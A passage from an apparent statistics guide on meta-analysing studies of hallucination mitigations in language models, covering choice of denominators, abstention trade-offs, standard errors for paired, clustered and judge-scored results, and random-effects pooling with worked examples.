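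When a model may decline to answer, each question has three possible outcomes (right, wrong or abstained), and a hallucination rate reduces them to two. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. With a mitigation, it gets 40 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 45.

| Measure | Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, out of all questions | 40% | 15% | 0.26 |
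| Wrong, out of attempts | 44% | 27% | 0.47 |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 80% | 25% | 0.08 |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50% | 40% | 0.67 |

The first three rows describe the same responses, but their odds ratios differ by a factor of more than five. Mixing them in a meta-analysis would produce large disagreements between benchmarks only because the scores were calculated differently.

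The third row is the easiest to improve without any skill. If the original model tossed a coin before each answer and withheld the answer on heads, it would get about 25 right and 20 wrong, and abstain on 55. Its rate out of questions not answered correctly would fall from 80% to 27%, almost as low as with the real mitigation, while its rate out of attempts would stay at 44%.

Current benchmarks use all three denominators. Jackson and colleagues use the third for AA-Omniscience. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), which tests how well health-care assistants remember their users, also uses the third and detects refusals by searching for stock phrases. Vectara leaves refusals out, so its denominator is attempts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists Vectara's leaderboard and AA-Omniscience next to each other under factuality, although their percentages have different denominators.

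*KGHaluBench* (2026), which takes its questions from a database of linked facts, divides the number of hallucinated responses by the number of all responses. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each matched the facts in 38.8% of their responses, but their hallucination rates were 30.0% and 58.7% because Llama abstained far more often. By AA-Omniscience's formula, their rates would be 49% and 96%.

Reviewers can often convert a rate from one denominator to another. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to 81% of the 61% of questions it didn't get right, or 49% of all questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave wrong answers to 22% of all questions. As a share of attempted questions, ignoring partly correct answers, the rates are about 56% for GPT-5 and 58% for Haiku. The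 two models were wrong about equally often when they answered, so abstention accounts for almost all of the gap between the published rates.

Scores based on some definitions of hallucination are hard to convert to a common scale. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a stress test of 100 TruthfulQA questions given without supporting evidence. In this test, any answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one, and any abstention counts as correct. Results scored this way should be grouped separately.

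The total number of questions is the best of the three denominators for pooling. The other two include only some of the questions, and the mitigation changes which ones. Higgins and colleagues describe the same problem in fertility trials, where the miscarriage rate per pregnancy leaves out women who did not become pregnant. They advise redefining such outcomes so that the analysis includes everyone in the trial.

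### Errors and correct answers as two linked outcomes

Even with that denominator, a model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that many reported reductions are mostly additional refusals. In their simulation, a model with a typical ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. With the best such ability they found in published studies, the model still lost about 28%.

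A meta-analysis should therefore pool two effect sizes from each comparison, the log odds ratio for wrong answers and the log odds ratio for correct answers, both calculated over all questions. They are linked because they come from the same responses, each of which falls into only one category. If errors fall and correct answers rise, the mitigation has probably given the model knowledge it lacked. If both fall, the mitigation has made the model decline to answer more often, and readers can judge whether the drop in errors is worth the loss of correct answers.

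Results from *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) show what the second outcome adds. In its method, the model lists the information a question requires, rates its confidence in each item, and answers only if the average is at least 0.9. In the baseline, the model reasons before answering and is not allowed to abstain. The figures are averages over eleven models on TruthfulQA and five on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

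| Share of all questions | Baseline | With the method | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, wrong | 13.1% | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA, correct | 86.9% | 78.7% | 0.56 |
| Natural Questions, wrong | 41.2% | 27.4% | 0.54 |
| Natural Questions, correct | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.88 |

The method did fairly well on both tests if we count only errors, but the models also lost correct answers. They lost about two for every error they avoided on TruthfulQA, and about one for every four errors they avoided on Natural Questions. These results warrant some caution because the small Mistral 7B and the far more capable GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same on TruthfulQA, which is odd.

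Pooling the two outcomes separately, rather than as a single combined score, lets readers decide how much weight to give errors. The Omniscience Index, a combined score that Jackson and colleagues use alongside the hallucination rate, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and divides by all questions. It therefore penalizes an error exactly as much as it rewards a correct answer, which may suit a quiz better than a pharmacy, where errors can harm people. A model that abstained from every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

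Even with two outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the baseline model could have made the same trade-off just by being more cautious. Yona and colleagues want researchers to publish the whole curve of errors against correct answers, so that others can compare methods at the same error rate.

The main objection is practical, because few papers report both outcomes. Liu and colleagues, for example, report 93% accuracy for the model with the inserts but no matching figure for the model without them. The missing outcome can sometimes be calculated. On a test without abstention, every answer is either correct or wrong, so one outcome gives the other. When a test allows abstention, the share of wrong answers equals the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly, so any two of these figures give the third. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive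 Tasks Yet* (2025) uses this identity in a proof about abstention.

A paper that reports only the error rate among attempts cannot contribute to either analysis unless its authors supply the counts. A paper that reports errors out of all questions, but not correct answers, can still contribute to the analysis of errors. The reviewer should mark such papers and check whether they show larger improvements than the rest, since researchers have less reason to publish an accuracy figure that went down.

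## How uncertain each published result is

Analysts need a standard error for each effect size in a pooled average because they typically weight each comparison by one divided by its sampling variance, which is the square of the standard error. Under this weighting, if a published standard error is half as large as it should be, the result gets four times the weight it should have.

Researchers who test language models often report no standard error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed 13 widely used benchmarks and annotation studies and found that most had no measure of uncertainty. Four had confidence intervals, but these covered only the uncertainty from sampling the test questions.

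### The number of questions

If the runs with and without the mitigation are independent, the sampling variance of the log odds ratio depends on four counts:

Var(log OR) = 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of baseline outputs with and without a hallucination, and *c* and *d* are the same counts with the mitigation. In the prescription study by Liu and colleagues, the counts are 42, 171, 10 and 203. The log odds ratio is −1.61 and its variance is 0.135, so its standard error is 0.37.

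About three-quarters of that variance comes from the smallest count, the 10 reviews that still contained a hallucination. A large test of a model that rarely hallucinates can therefore be less informative than a small test of one that often does. Suppose a mitigation halves the odds of hallucination. The standard error is about 0.28 with 1,000 outputs per run and a baseline rate of 4%, but about 0.20 with 200 outputs per run and a baseline rate of 60%.

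The formula is an approximation that works best with large counts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that the usual error bars are adequate for benchmarks with thousands of questions but too narrow for those with fewer than a few hundred. Many medical hallucination benchmarks have fewer than a few hundred questions.

### Testing both versions on the same questions

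Researchers usually test the model with and without the mitigation on the same questions. A question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other, so part of the random variation from the choice of questions affects both rates equally and cancels out of the difference.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this reasoning from other sciences to language-model testing, and later work on the subject builds on that paper. Miller's main advice for comparisons is to analyse the difference on each question instead of the two averages. The standard error of the difference is then

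SE(paired) = √(SE₀² + SE₁² − 2*r* × SE₀ × SE₁)

where SE₀ and SE₁ are the standard errors of the two rates and *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If *r* is zero, the last term vanishes and the formula gives the unpaired standard error.

Liu and colleagues published the paired counts for their 213 prescriptions:

| | Hallucination with inserts | No hallucination with inserts |
|---|---|---|
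| **Hallucination without inserts** | 9 | 33 |
| **No hallucination without inserts** | 1 | 170 |

Ignoring the pairing, the standard error of the risk difference is √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n* + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*), or 3.1 percentage points. The paired version needs only the two counts that changed. If *u* prescriptions had a hallucination only without the inserts and *v* only with them, it is

SE(paired) = √(*u* + *v* − (*u* − *v*)²/*n*) / *n*

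With *u* = 33, *v* = 1 and *n* = 213, the standard error is 2.5 points. The correlation between the two sets of labels is 0.39. Applying the same correlation to the log odds ratio lowers its standard error from 0.37 to 0.30, which raises the study's weight by about 50%.

The matched-pairs odds ratio of 1/33 has a different standard error, which on the log scale is √(1/33 + 1/1), or about 1.02. It is this large because only one prescription got worse. The standard error of one kind of odds ratio is not valid for the other.

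Software now does most of these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a free Python library that takes a table of scores for each question and calculates paired tests, confidence intervals and the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. But researchers seldom publish the question-level scores it needs.

### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about one passage, translations of each question into several languages, or several turns of one conversation. A model that misreads the passage may get all of its questions wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

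The clustered standard error accounts for this. The analyst subtracts the average score from each score, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, and sums the squares:

SE(clustered) = √( Σ over groups (Σ within group (*s* − *s̄*))² ) / *n*

where *s* is the score on a question, *s̄* is the average score and *n* is the number of questions. If both versions of the model answered the same questions, the analyst puts the difference between the two scores in place of *s*, which gives the paired and clustered standard error.

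Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). The ratio was 1.9 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.1 on the reading test RACE-H. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) found average ratios of 1.4 to 2.1 in simulations. The ratio was highest where groups were larger and more strongly correlated.

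A reviewer without the individual scores can still estimate how grouping affects the standard error. If each group has *m* questions and scores in the same group have correlation *ρ*, the reviewer should multiply the ordinary standard error by about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). The MGSM ratio implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.3.

Claude Opus 4.5's 600 coding responses on HalluHard come from conversations with three responses each, so a *ρ* of 0.3 would raise the standard error from 1.8 to about 2.3 points. If all three responses in each conversation always had the same result, the standard error would be 3.1 points. These figures apply to a single rate. For a comparison between two versions, *ρ* should be the correlation of the differences within a group, which may be much lower.

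### Repeated answers

A chatbot may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, because it selects words partly at random. The variance of an average score therefore has two parts:

Var = (*V*(questions) + *V*(answers)/*K*) / *n*

*V*(questions) is the variance in difficulty between questions, *V*(answers) is the average variance between repeated answers to one question, and *K* is the number of answers per question. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Using two answers per question instead of one then cuts the score's variance by a third, and using four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because they don't reduce the variance between questions.

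Five answers to each of 200 questions are not 1,000 independent observations. The analyst should either average the five scores for each question first or treat the five answers to each question as a group.

Researchers sometimes try to reduce this uncertainty by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, it always answers correctly at temperature zero, so the randomness turns into larger differences between questions. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that some randomness persists even with a fixed random seed or a lower temperature.

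A published confidence interval may cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing found this on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer. The leaderboard's intervals reflected only reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software through which each model worked, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. A reviewer should check what the researchers varied to get a published interval before using it.

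### Prompt wording

Researchers usually use one prompt wording throughout an evaluation. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested how much this choice affects results, using 16 models from six families and eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They shuffled the answer options or the worked examples in the prompt, or used a program to paraphrase the text when neither was possible. They measured how much accuracy varied between prompts and the share of questions for which at least two prompts led to different answers. They call this share ambiguity, and the general pattern prompt multiplicity.

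The table shows three of the models. The figure after ± is the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts. Med-HALT tests medical knowledge.

| Model | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA answers that changed | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20.1% ± 1.3 | 22.9% | 29.0% ± 0.4 | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33.0% ± 1.0 | 21.8% | 34.8% ± 0.4 | 60.5% |
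| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39.3% ± 0.8 | 17.1% | 34.6% ± 0.2 | 31.0% |

Accuracy barely moved even where most answers changed, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A meta-analysis pools rates, so the extra variance between prompts is modest for these benchmarks. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, including it raises the standard error for Llama 2 13B Chat from about 1.6 points to about 1.9.

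Answers that change with the order of the options matter more for paired comparisons. If half the answers change this way, scores from two runs with different prompts will be less strongly correlated, and the paired standard error will be closer to the unpaired one.

Retrieval adds another source of variation. When Ganesh and colleagues let models retrieve Wikipedia text on two of the benchmarks, hallucinations fell overall, but some errors that had been the same under every prompt began to vary. The search often returned different documents for different paraphrases of one question. A test of retrieval that uses a single wording therefore includes some chance variation that the baseline without retrieval does not.

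All 16 models are old and fairly small, and the multiple-choice format does not let them abstain. A reviewer should treat an instruction that invites abstention as a different intervention, not as noise, because it changes more than the wording.

### The choice of judge

Messing measured several sources of error together. In one experiment, three language models judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, each with five wordings of the instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty, and averaging over several judges reduced it more than any other single change.

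In an earlier version of the paper, the usual standard errors were 40 to 60% smaller than the corrected ones. In the current version, they are 53 to 70% smaller for the tests of safety and political ideology, so the corrected errors there are about two to three times as large as the usual ones.

Adding more questions does not solve this problem. Messing had three models score 4,676 pairs of chatbot responses that people had voted on, using each of five prompts, and tried to estimate the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. With 100 pairs and one combination, the usual 95% interval contained that average about as often as it should. With 2,000 pairs, it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result from one judge with one prompt.

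Messing's correction applies to single scores, so it is probably too large for tests of mitigations, which compare two runs. If one judge scores both runs, a judge that is strict with everything raises both rates, and much of that effect cancels out in the comparison. The comparison can still be biased if the judge is stricter with one run than the other.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

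A judge's sensitivity is the share of real hallucinations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. The observed rate is made up of real hallucinations that the judge caught and sound outputs that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

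and dividing by the last bracket gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for language-model judges.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags hallucinations in 20% of outputs at baseline and 10% with a mitigation. The corrected rates are 0.15/0.75 = 20% and 0.05/0.75 = 6.7%. At baseline, the missed hallucinations and false alarms cancel out. With the mitigation, there are fewer hallucinations to miss and more sound outputs to flag wrongly, so the judge overstates the rate. Correcting the rates lowers the odds ratio from 0.44 to 0.29, so the uncorrected figures understated the mitigation's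 benefit.

The correction also increases the uncertainty. With 200 separate outputs in each run, the standard error of the log odds ratio rises from 0.29 to 0.51, even if the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. A reviewer who corrects the effect but keeps the old standard error would give the result about three times the weight it should have.

In practice, researchers estimate the judge's error rates from a limited number of human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs labelled by people, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968). The confidence interval included the uncertainty about the judge because the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of papers and new values for the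 two error rates, then applied the correction each time.

The correction needs separate rates for missed hallucinations and false alarms, so a single agreement figure, such as the 87.9% for HalluHard's judge, is not enough. The formula can also give a negative estimate of the true rate when the observed rate is low. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, so an observed rate of 4% would produce a negative estimate.

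### When the mitigation changes the judge's error rates

The example above used the same sensitivity and specificity for both runs, but a mitigation can change them. Retrieval, for instance, may give false claims a plausible citation and make them harder to spot.

Suppose the true rate is 20% both with and without a mitigation, but the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60 when the mitigation is used. The observed rate then falls from 20% to 16%. If the analyst corrects both rates with the original sensitivity, the second becomes 14.7%, which makes a useless mitigation look even better. If the true rate had risen to 22% with the mitigation, the corrected rate would still have been about 16%.

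*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this problem in comparisons between models. The bias grows as the divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, gets smaller. The divisor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In a test on biology questions, the divisor was 0.09 for a judge's verdicts on one model and 0.38 for its verdicts on the other. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models gave a high-confidence result in favour of the wrong model.

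Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model. For mitigations, this means having people label a sample of outputs from both the baseline and the mitigated run. If researchers have labeled only baseline outputs, the reviewer should use the uncorrected counts in the main analysis and check how much the result changes under several plausible pairs of error rates.

### Recovering missing standard errors

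A missing standard error is easiest to recover from counts. A rate of 4.7% in 213 prescriptions must mean 10 hallucinations, since 9 would be 4.2% and 11 would be 5.2%. Two rates and their denominators therefore give all four counts in the formula for the log odds ratio. Chandrahas did something similar for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, for which only the overall accuracies were public. Chandrahas treated the scores as unpaired and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

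A reviewer can also calculate the standard error from a published confidence interval, if the interval covers the right sources of error. For an odds ratio with a 95% interval, the reviewer takes the logarithms of the two limits and divides their difference by 3.92, because the interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way on the log scale.

The pairing is harder to recover, but a reader can sometimes calculate it from the totals and a test statistic. Liu and colleagues report a value of 28.26 for McNemar's test, which compares *u* and *v*, the counts of the two kinds of changed result. With the usual adjustment for small samples, the statistic is (|*u* − *v*| − 1)²/(*u* + *v*). The totals are 42 and 10, so *u* − *v* is 32 and *u* + *v* must be 31²/28.26, or 34. The paired counts are therefore 33 and 1.

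If the reviewer cannot recover the pairing, they have to try several assumed correlations. For the prescription study, correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 give standard errors of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.30 for the log odds ratio. A correlation of 0.5 would be impossible, because when the mitigation lowers the rate, the correlation between two sets of yes/no labels cannot exceed the square root of the odds ratio, which here is 0.45. Assuming zero is usually cautious, because it gives the comparison less weight.

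### Checking percentages against counts

Published percentages sometimes do not match the counts reported with them. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) showed seven models 180 medical images, with and without information about the patient. Radiologists recorded a hallucination if a model invented a finding or misidentified the type of scan or the body part. The results section gives the hallucination rate without patient information as 83.5% (1,026 of 1,260 responses), but two sentences later it gives 81.4% for the same fraction.

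Dividing 1,026 by 1,260 gives 81.4%. The counts for the seven models also add up to 1,026, and adding the 849 hallucinated responses from the other run gives the published total of 1,875. Using 83.5% instead would change the log odds ratio for adding patient information from −0.75 to −0.90.

The paper gives 1,026 as both the number of responses with any hallucination and the number with an invented finding. But two models refused to interpret one scan, and the researchers counted those refusals as misidentifications. A refusal contains no invented finding, so the count for any hallucination should be at least two higher than the count for invented findings. A reviewer should use the 1,026 from the table and ask the researchers which count is right.

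The 1,260 responses are not independent either, because all seven models saw the same 180 images. Von der Stück and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis, but a reviewer who used 1,260 as the sample size in the simple formula would be treating the responses as independent. It is better to extract one comparison per model, such as Gemini 2.0's fall from 108 hallucinated responses to 78 out of 180, and account for the shared images when pooling.

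## Computing a pooled effect with a random-effects model

Once each comparison has an effect size and a standard error, the analyst can average the effect sizes. The analyst first has to choose between two models of why the results differ, and that choice can determine whether a mitigation appears to work.

The common-effect model, which many authors call the fixed-effect model, assumes that the mitigation has the same true effect in every comparison:

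*y* = *μ* + *e*

Here *y* is the result of one comparison, such as a log odds ratio; *μ* is the true effect; and *e* is chance error with standard error *s*. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* limits the assumption of a single true effect to studies that are alike in population, design, intervention and outcome.

The random-effects model adds a term:

*y* = *μ* + *u* + *e*

The true effect now varies between comparisons, and *u* is the amount by which a comparison's true effect differs from the average true effect, *μ*. The model usually assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation *τ* (tau). If *τ* is zero, the two models are the same.

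A single true effect is hard to defend for most collections of hallucination results. Web search, for example, helped Claude Opus 4.5 far more with research questions than with code. Brini and Leung treat the choice between a fixed-effect and a random-effects model as conceptual, so the analyst bases it on whether the studies could plausibly share one effect rather than on a statistical test.

### What the average means

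Nobody picked HalluHard or TruthfulQA at random from a list of possible benchmarks, but textbooks often explain the random-effects model by treating the studies as a random sample from a larger population. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call this explanation a common misinterpretation, because researchers design each study in response to earlier ones. Benchmark designers do the same when they remove questions that models have learned to answer.

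In the classical reading, the effects, not the studies, come from an imaginary population of similar effects. Higgins and colleagues prefer a Bayesian justification called exchangeability. Before seeing the results, the analyst expects the effects to be similar but not identical, and has no reason to expect a larger effect in one comparison than in another. Exchangeability is a judgement about the comparisons, so it does not require random sampling.

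Exchangeability is a useful check for benchmarks. An analyst who expects retrieval to help more with obscure facts than with popular misconceptions should not treat tests of the two as exchangeable. The analyst can put them in separate groups or add question type to the model to explain the variation.

Even a well-justified average is an incomplete summary. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which showed no variation in effect, with 80 invented trials whose effects varied widely. They built the invented set to have exactly the same random-effects average and standard error as the real one. A reader who saw only the average could not tell whether the treatment's effect was consistent or unpredictable.

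### Early uses in language research

Language researchers have known about random-effects models for over a decade but have rarely used them. *Estimating effect size across datasets* (Søgaard, 2013) compared two simple methods of sorting newsgroup posts by topic on 25 datasets. The common-effect model gave an average error reduction of 4.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.9% to 5.2%. The random-effects interval ran from −6.5% to 6.6%, which left it unclear whether there was any improvement on average.

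Søgaard also tested how well each kind of average predicted the results on five new datasets. When the averages came from five datasets, the plain mean had an average error of 0.17, compared with about 0.04 for both meta-analytic models. With 15 datasets, all three had an error of about 0.08. The random-effects model predicted no better than the common-effect model, so its main benefit here was a more realistic interval. The error reductions also failed tests of normality, which is a reason to treat any such interval as approximate.

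*Meta-Analysis for Retrieval Experiments Involving Multiple Test Collections* (Soboroff, 2018) brought the approach to research on search engines. The Ranger toolkit (Sertkan et al., 2023) followed that work and uses the algorithm below.

### The algorithm, line by line

In 1986, Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird published the best-known method for fitting a random-effects model. The table shows its first steps for five invented comparisons of one mitigation. Each log odds ratio *y* gets a weight *w* = 1/*s*².

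| Invented comparison | *y* | *s* | *w* | *w* × *y* | *w* × *y*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.90 | 0.20 | 25 | −22.5 | 20.25 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.20 | 25 | −12.5 | 6.25 |
| C | −0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | −10.0 | 1.00 |
| D | −1.20 | 0.25 | 16 | −19.2 | 23.04 |
| E | +0.20 | 0.20 | 25 | +5.0 | 1.00 |
| Sum | | | 191 | −59.2 | 51.54 |

The first step is the common-effect average:

Σ*wy* / Σ*w* = −59.2 / 191 = −0.310

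The pooled log odds ratio of −0.310 has a standard error of √(1/191), or 0.072, so its 95% interval is −0.310 ± 1.96 × 0.072. Exponentiating gives an odds ratio of 0.73, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.85. The whole interval is below 1, which under this model indicates that the mitigation reduces hallucination.

The second step measures how far the results lie from that average, relative to their standard errors:

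*Q* = Σ*wy*² − (Σ*wy*)² / Σ*w* = 51.54 − 18.35 = 33.2

If all *k* comparisons had the same true effect, *Q* would average about *k* − 1, which is 4 here. This number, called the degrees of freedom, is one less than the number of comparisons because the average effect is estimated from the same data.

The third step converts the excess into an estimate of tau-squared, the variance of the true effects. When the true effects vary, each result has a variance of *s*² + *τ*² instead of *s*², and the expected value of *Q* rises to

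(*k* − 1) + *τ*² × *C*, where *C* = Σ*w* − Σ*w*² / Σ*w*

In the example, *C* is 191 − 12,131/191, or 127.5. Setting the expected value equal to the observed one gives

*τ*² = (33.2 − 4) / 127.5 = 0.229

Tau is therefore 0.48. If *Q* is less than *k* − 1, the formula gives a negative number and the analyst uses zero.

The fourth step repeats the average with new weights, *w\** = 1/(*s*² + *τ*²):

| Comparison | Share of weight, common-effect | *w\** | Share of weight, random-effects |
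|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.1% | 3.72 | 19.8% |
| B | 13.1% | 3.72 | 19.8% |
| C | 52.4% | 4.18 | 22.3% |
| D | 8.4% | 3.43 | 18.3% |
| E | 13.1% | 3.72 | 19.8% |

The new average is −9.00/18.77, or −0.479, and its standard error is √(1/18.77), or 0.231. The odds ratio is 0.62, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.97. The estimated benefit is larger than before because comparison C, where the mitigation did little, now has less than half its earlier share of the weight.

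The calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Comparisons that share a model or a set of questions need an extension such as a multilevel model.

### Why large benchmarks lose their advantage

Comparison C has half the standard error of A, and halving a standard error takes about four times as many questions. C gets four times A's weight in the common-effect model, but only 13% more than A in the random-effects model. The random-effects model adds the between-comparison variance, 0.229, to each sampling variance. The sampling variances range from only 0.01 to 0.06, so the totals are similar.

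The weights are nearly equal because adding questions to one benchmark makes only that benchmark's effect more certain. If C had a million questions, its effect would be known almost exactly, but it would still be one of five effects that differ widely. Its weight could not exceed 1/*τ*², or 4.4.

Anyone planning new tests would gain more precision by adding benchmarks than by adding questions to the existing five. If tau stayed at 0.48, unlimited questions on all five benchmarks would reduce the standard error of the average only from 0.231 to 0.214. Five more benchmarks like the existing ones would reduce it to about 0.163.

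A random-effects model gives a small, careless test almost as much weight as a large, careful one. If small tests tend to exaggerate a mitigation's effect, the random-effects average will exaggerate it more than the common-effect average does. The model accounts for a test's size only through the standard error, so the analyst has to judge quality separately.

When the benchmarks agree, tau is small and a benchmark's size again affects its weight. In one of Ranger's demonstrations, Sertkan and colleagues compared two language models on seven tasks, and the two tasks with the widest intervals received 0.7% and 1.7% of the weight.

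### The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman correction

The interval from 0.39 to 0.97 is computed as if tau-squared were known to be 0.229, but five results are too few to estimate it that precisely. The Q-profile method, a standard way to compute an interval for tau, gives 0.27 to 1.62 for the invented data.

Around 2000, two pairs of statisticians, Hartung and Knapp, and Sidik and Jonkman, independently proposed the same remedy. It leaves the average alone and changes the interval in two ways. The first is to multiply the standard error by √*q*, where

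*q* = Σ*w\**(*y* − *μ*)² / (*k* − 1)

and *μ* is the random-effects average. This compares the actual scatter of the results with the scatter that the model expects. In the example, *q* is 4.76/4, or 1.19, so the standard error rises from 0.231 to 0.252.

The second change replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's *t* distribution, which statisticians use when they estimate a spread from few observations. Five comparisons give *k* − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.78. The interval for the log odds ratio becomes −0.479 ± 2.78 × 0.252, or −1.18 to 0.22, which is 0.31 to 1.25 as an odds ratio.

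This interval now includes an odds ratio of 1, the value for no effect. The best estimate is still 0.62, and the five results have not changed. Most of the extra width comes from the multiplier, which alone makes the interval 42% wider.

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that the corrected interval considerably outperforms the uncorrected one, which often has the wrong rate of false positives. Brini and Leung recommend the correction as the primary method, especially when effects vary. Cochrane recommends it in its training material when the estimate of tau-squared is above zero and there are more than two studies. Sertkan and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.96 in Ranger, whereas the *t* multiplier for a test on seven tasks would be 2.45.

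The correction can also go wrong by making the interval narrower, if the results happen to lie unusually close together and *q* is therefore small. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, point out that *q* is always below 1 when the DerSimonian-Laird estimate of tau-squared is cut off at zero. The corrected interval can then be narrower than even the common-effect one, although the common-effect model makes the stronger assumption. They still consider the correction a suitable replacement for the standard method, but advise analysts to report the standard random-effects result beside it.

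A simple fix is to use 1 whenever *q* is smaller than 1. *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification* (Röver, Knapp and Friede, 2015) tested both versions on simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 11 studies, with 10,000 simulations for each setting. The original version worked well when the studies were equally precise. When some studies were ten times as large as others, its intervals missed the true average too often, particularly with few studies. The modified version largely avoided this problem, but its intervals were very conservative with only a handful of studies.

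Hallucination tests range from a couple of hundred items to several thousand, so the modified version is the safer default. It gives the same result in the invented example because *q* is already above 1.

Neither version is satisfactory with only two comparisons. The *t* multiplier is then 12.7, so pooling comparisons A and B by the original method would give an interval from 0.04 to 6.3, even though each shows a significant benefit on its own. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* proposes two alternatives that gave shorter intervals in simulations, with coverage closer to 95%.

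### Other ways to estimate tau

The DerSimonian-Laird formula tends to underestimate variation, according to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*. The main alternative is restricted maximum likelihood, or REML. It looks for the value of tau-squared that makes the observed scatter most probable, and allows for the fact that the average comes from the same data. The estimate satisfies

*τ*² = Σ*w\**²[(*y* − *μ*)² − *s*²] / Σ*w\**² + 1 / Σ*w\**

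Since *w\** and *μ* depend on tau-squared, a computer starts with a guess, calculates the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with each new result. On the invented data, a starting guess of 0.229 gives 0.264 after the first pass, and the estimate settles at 0.275.

This small change affects the conclusion if the analyst uses the uncorrected interval, which becomes 0.38 to 1.01 and now includes 1, the value for no effect. The corrected interval barely moves, from 0.31–1.25 to 0.31–1.24. Its width depends on the weights relative to one another, so shrinking them all in proportion doesn't change it. Langan and colleagues (2018) found the corrected interval similarly robust in simulations. They recommend REML over the other estimators they compared. Cochrane has made REML the default in its review software, but the default interval there is still the uncorrected one.

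Langan and colleagues warn that REML's estimate of how much the effects vary is still unreliable when there are few comparisons. Röver and colleagues give the example of three studies of a gene variant in childhood arthritis. REML and two other methods all estimated tau as zero, but the Q-profile interval for tau ran up to 0.33, which would mean that about 90% of the variation was real. For the pooled effect, the uncorrected and original corrected intervals both excluded the possibility of no effect, but the modified corrected interval did not.

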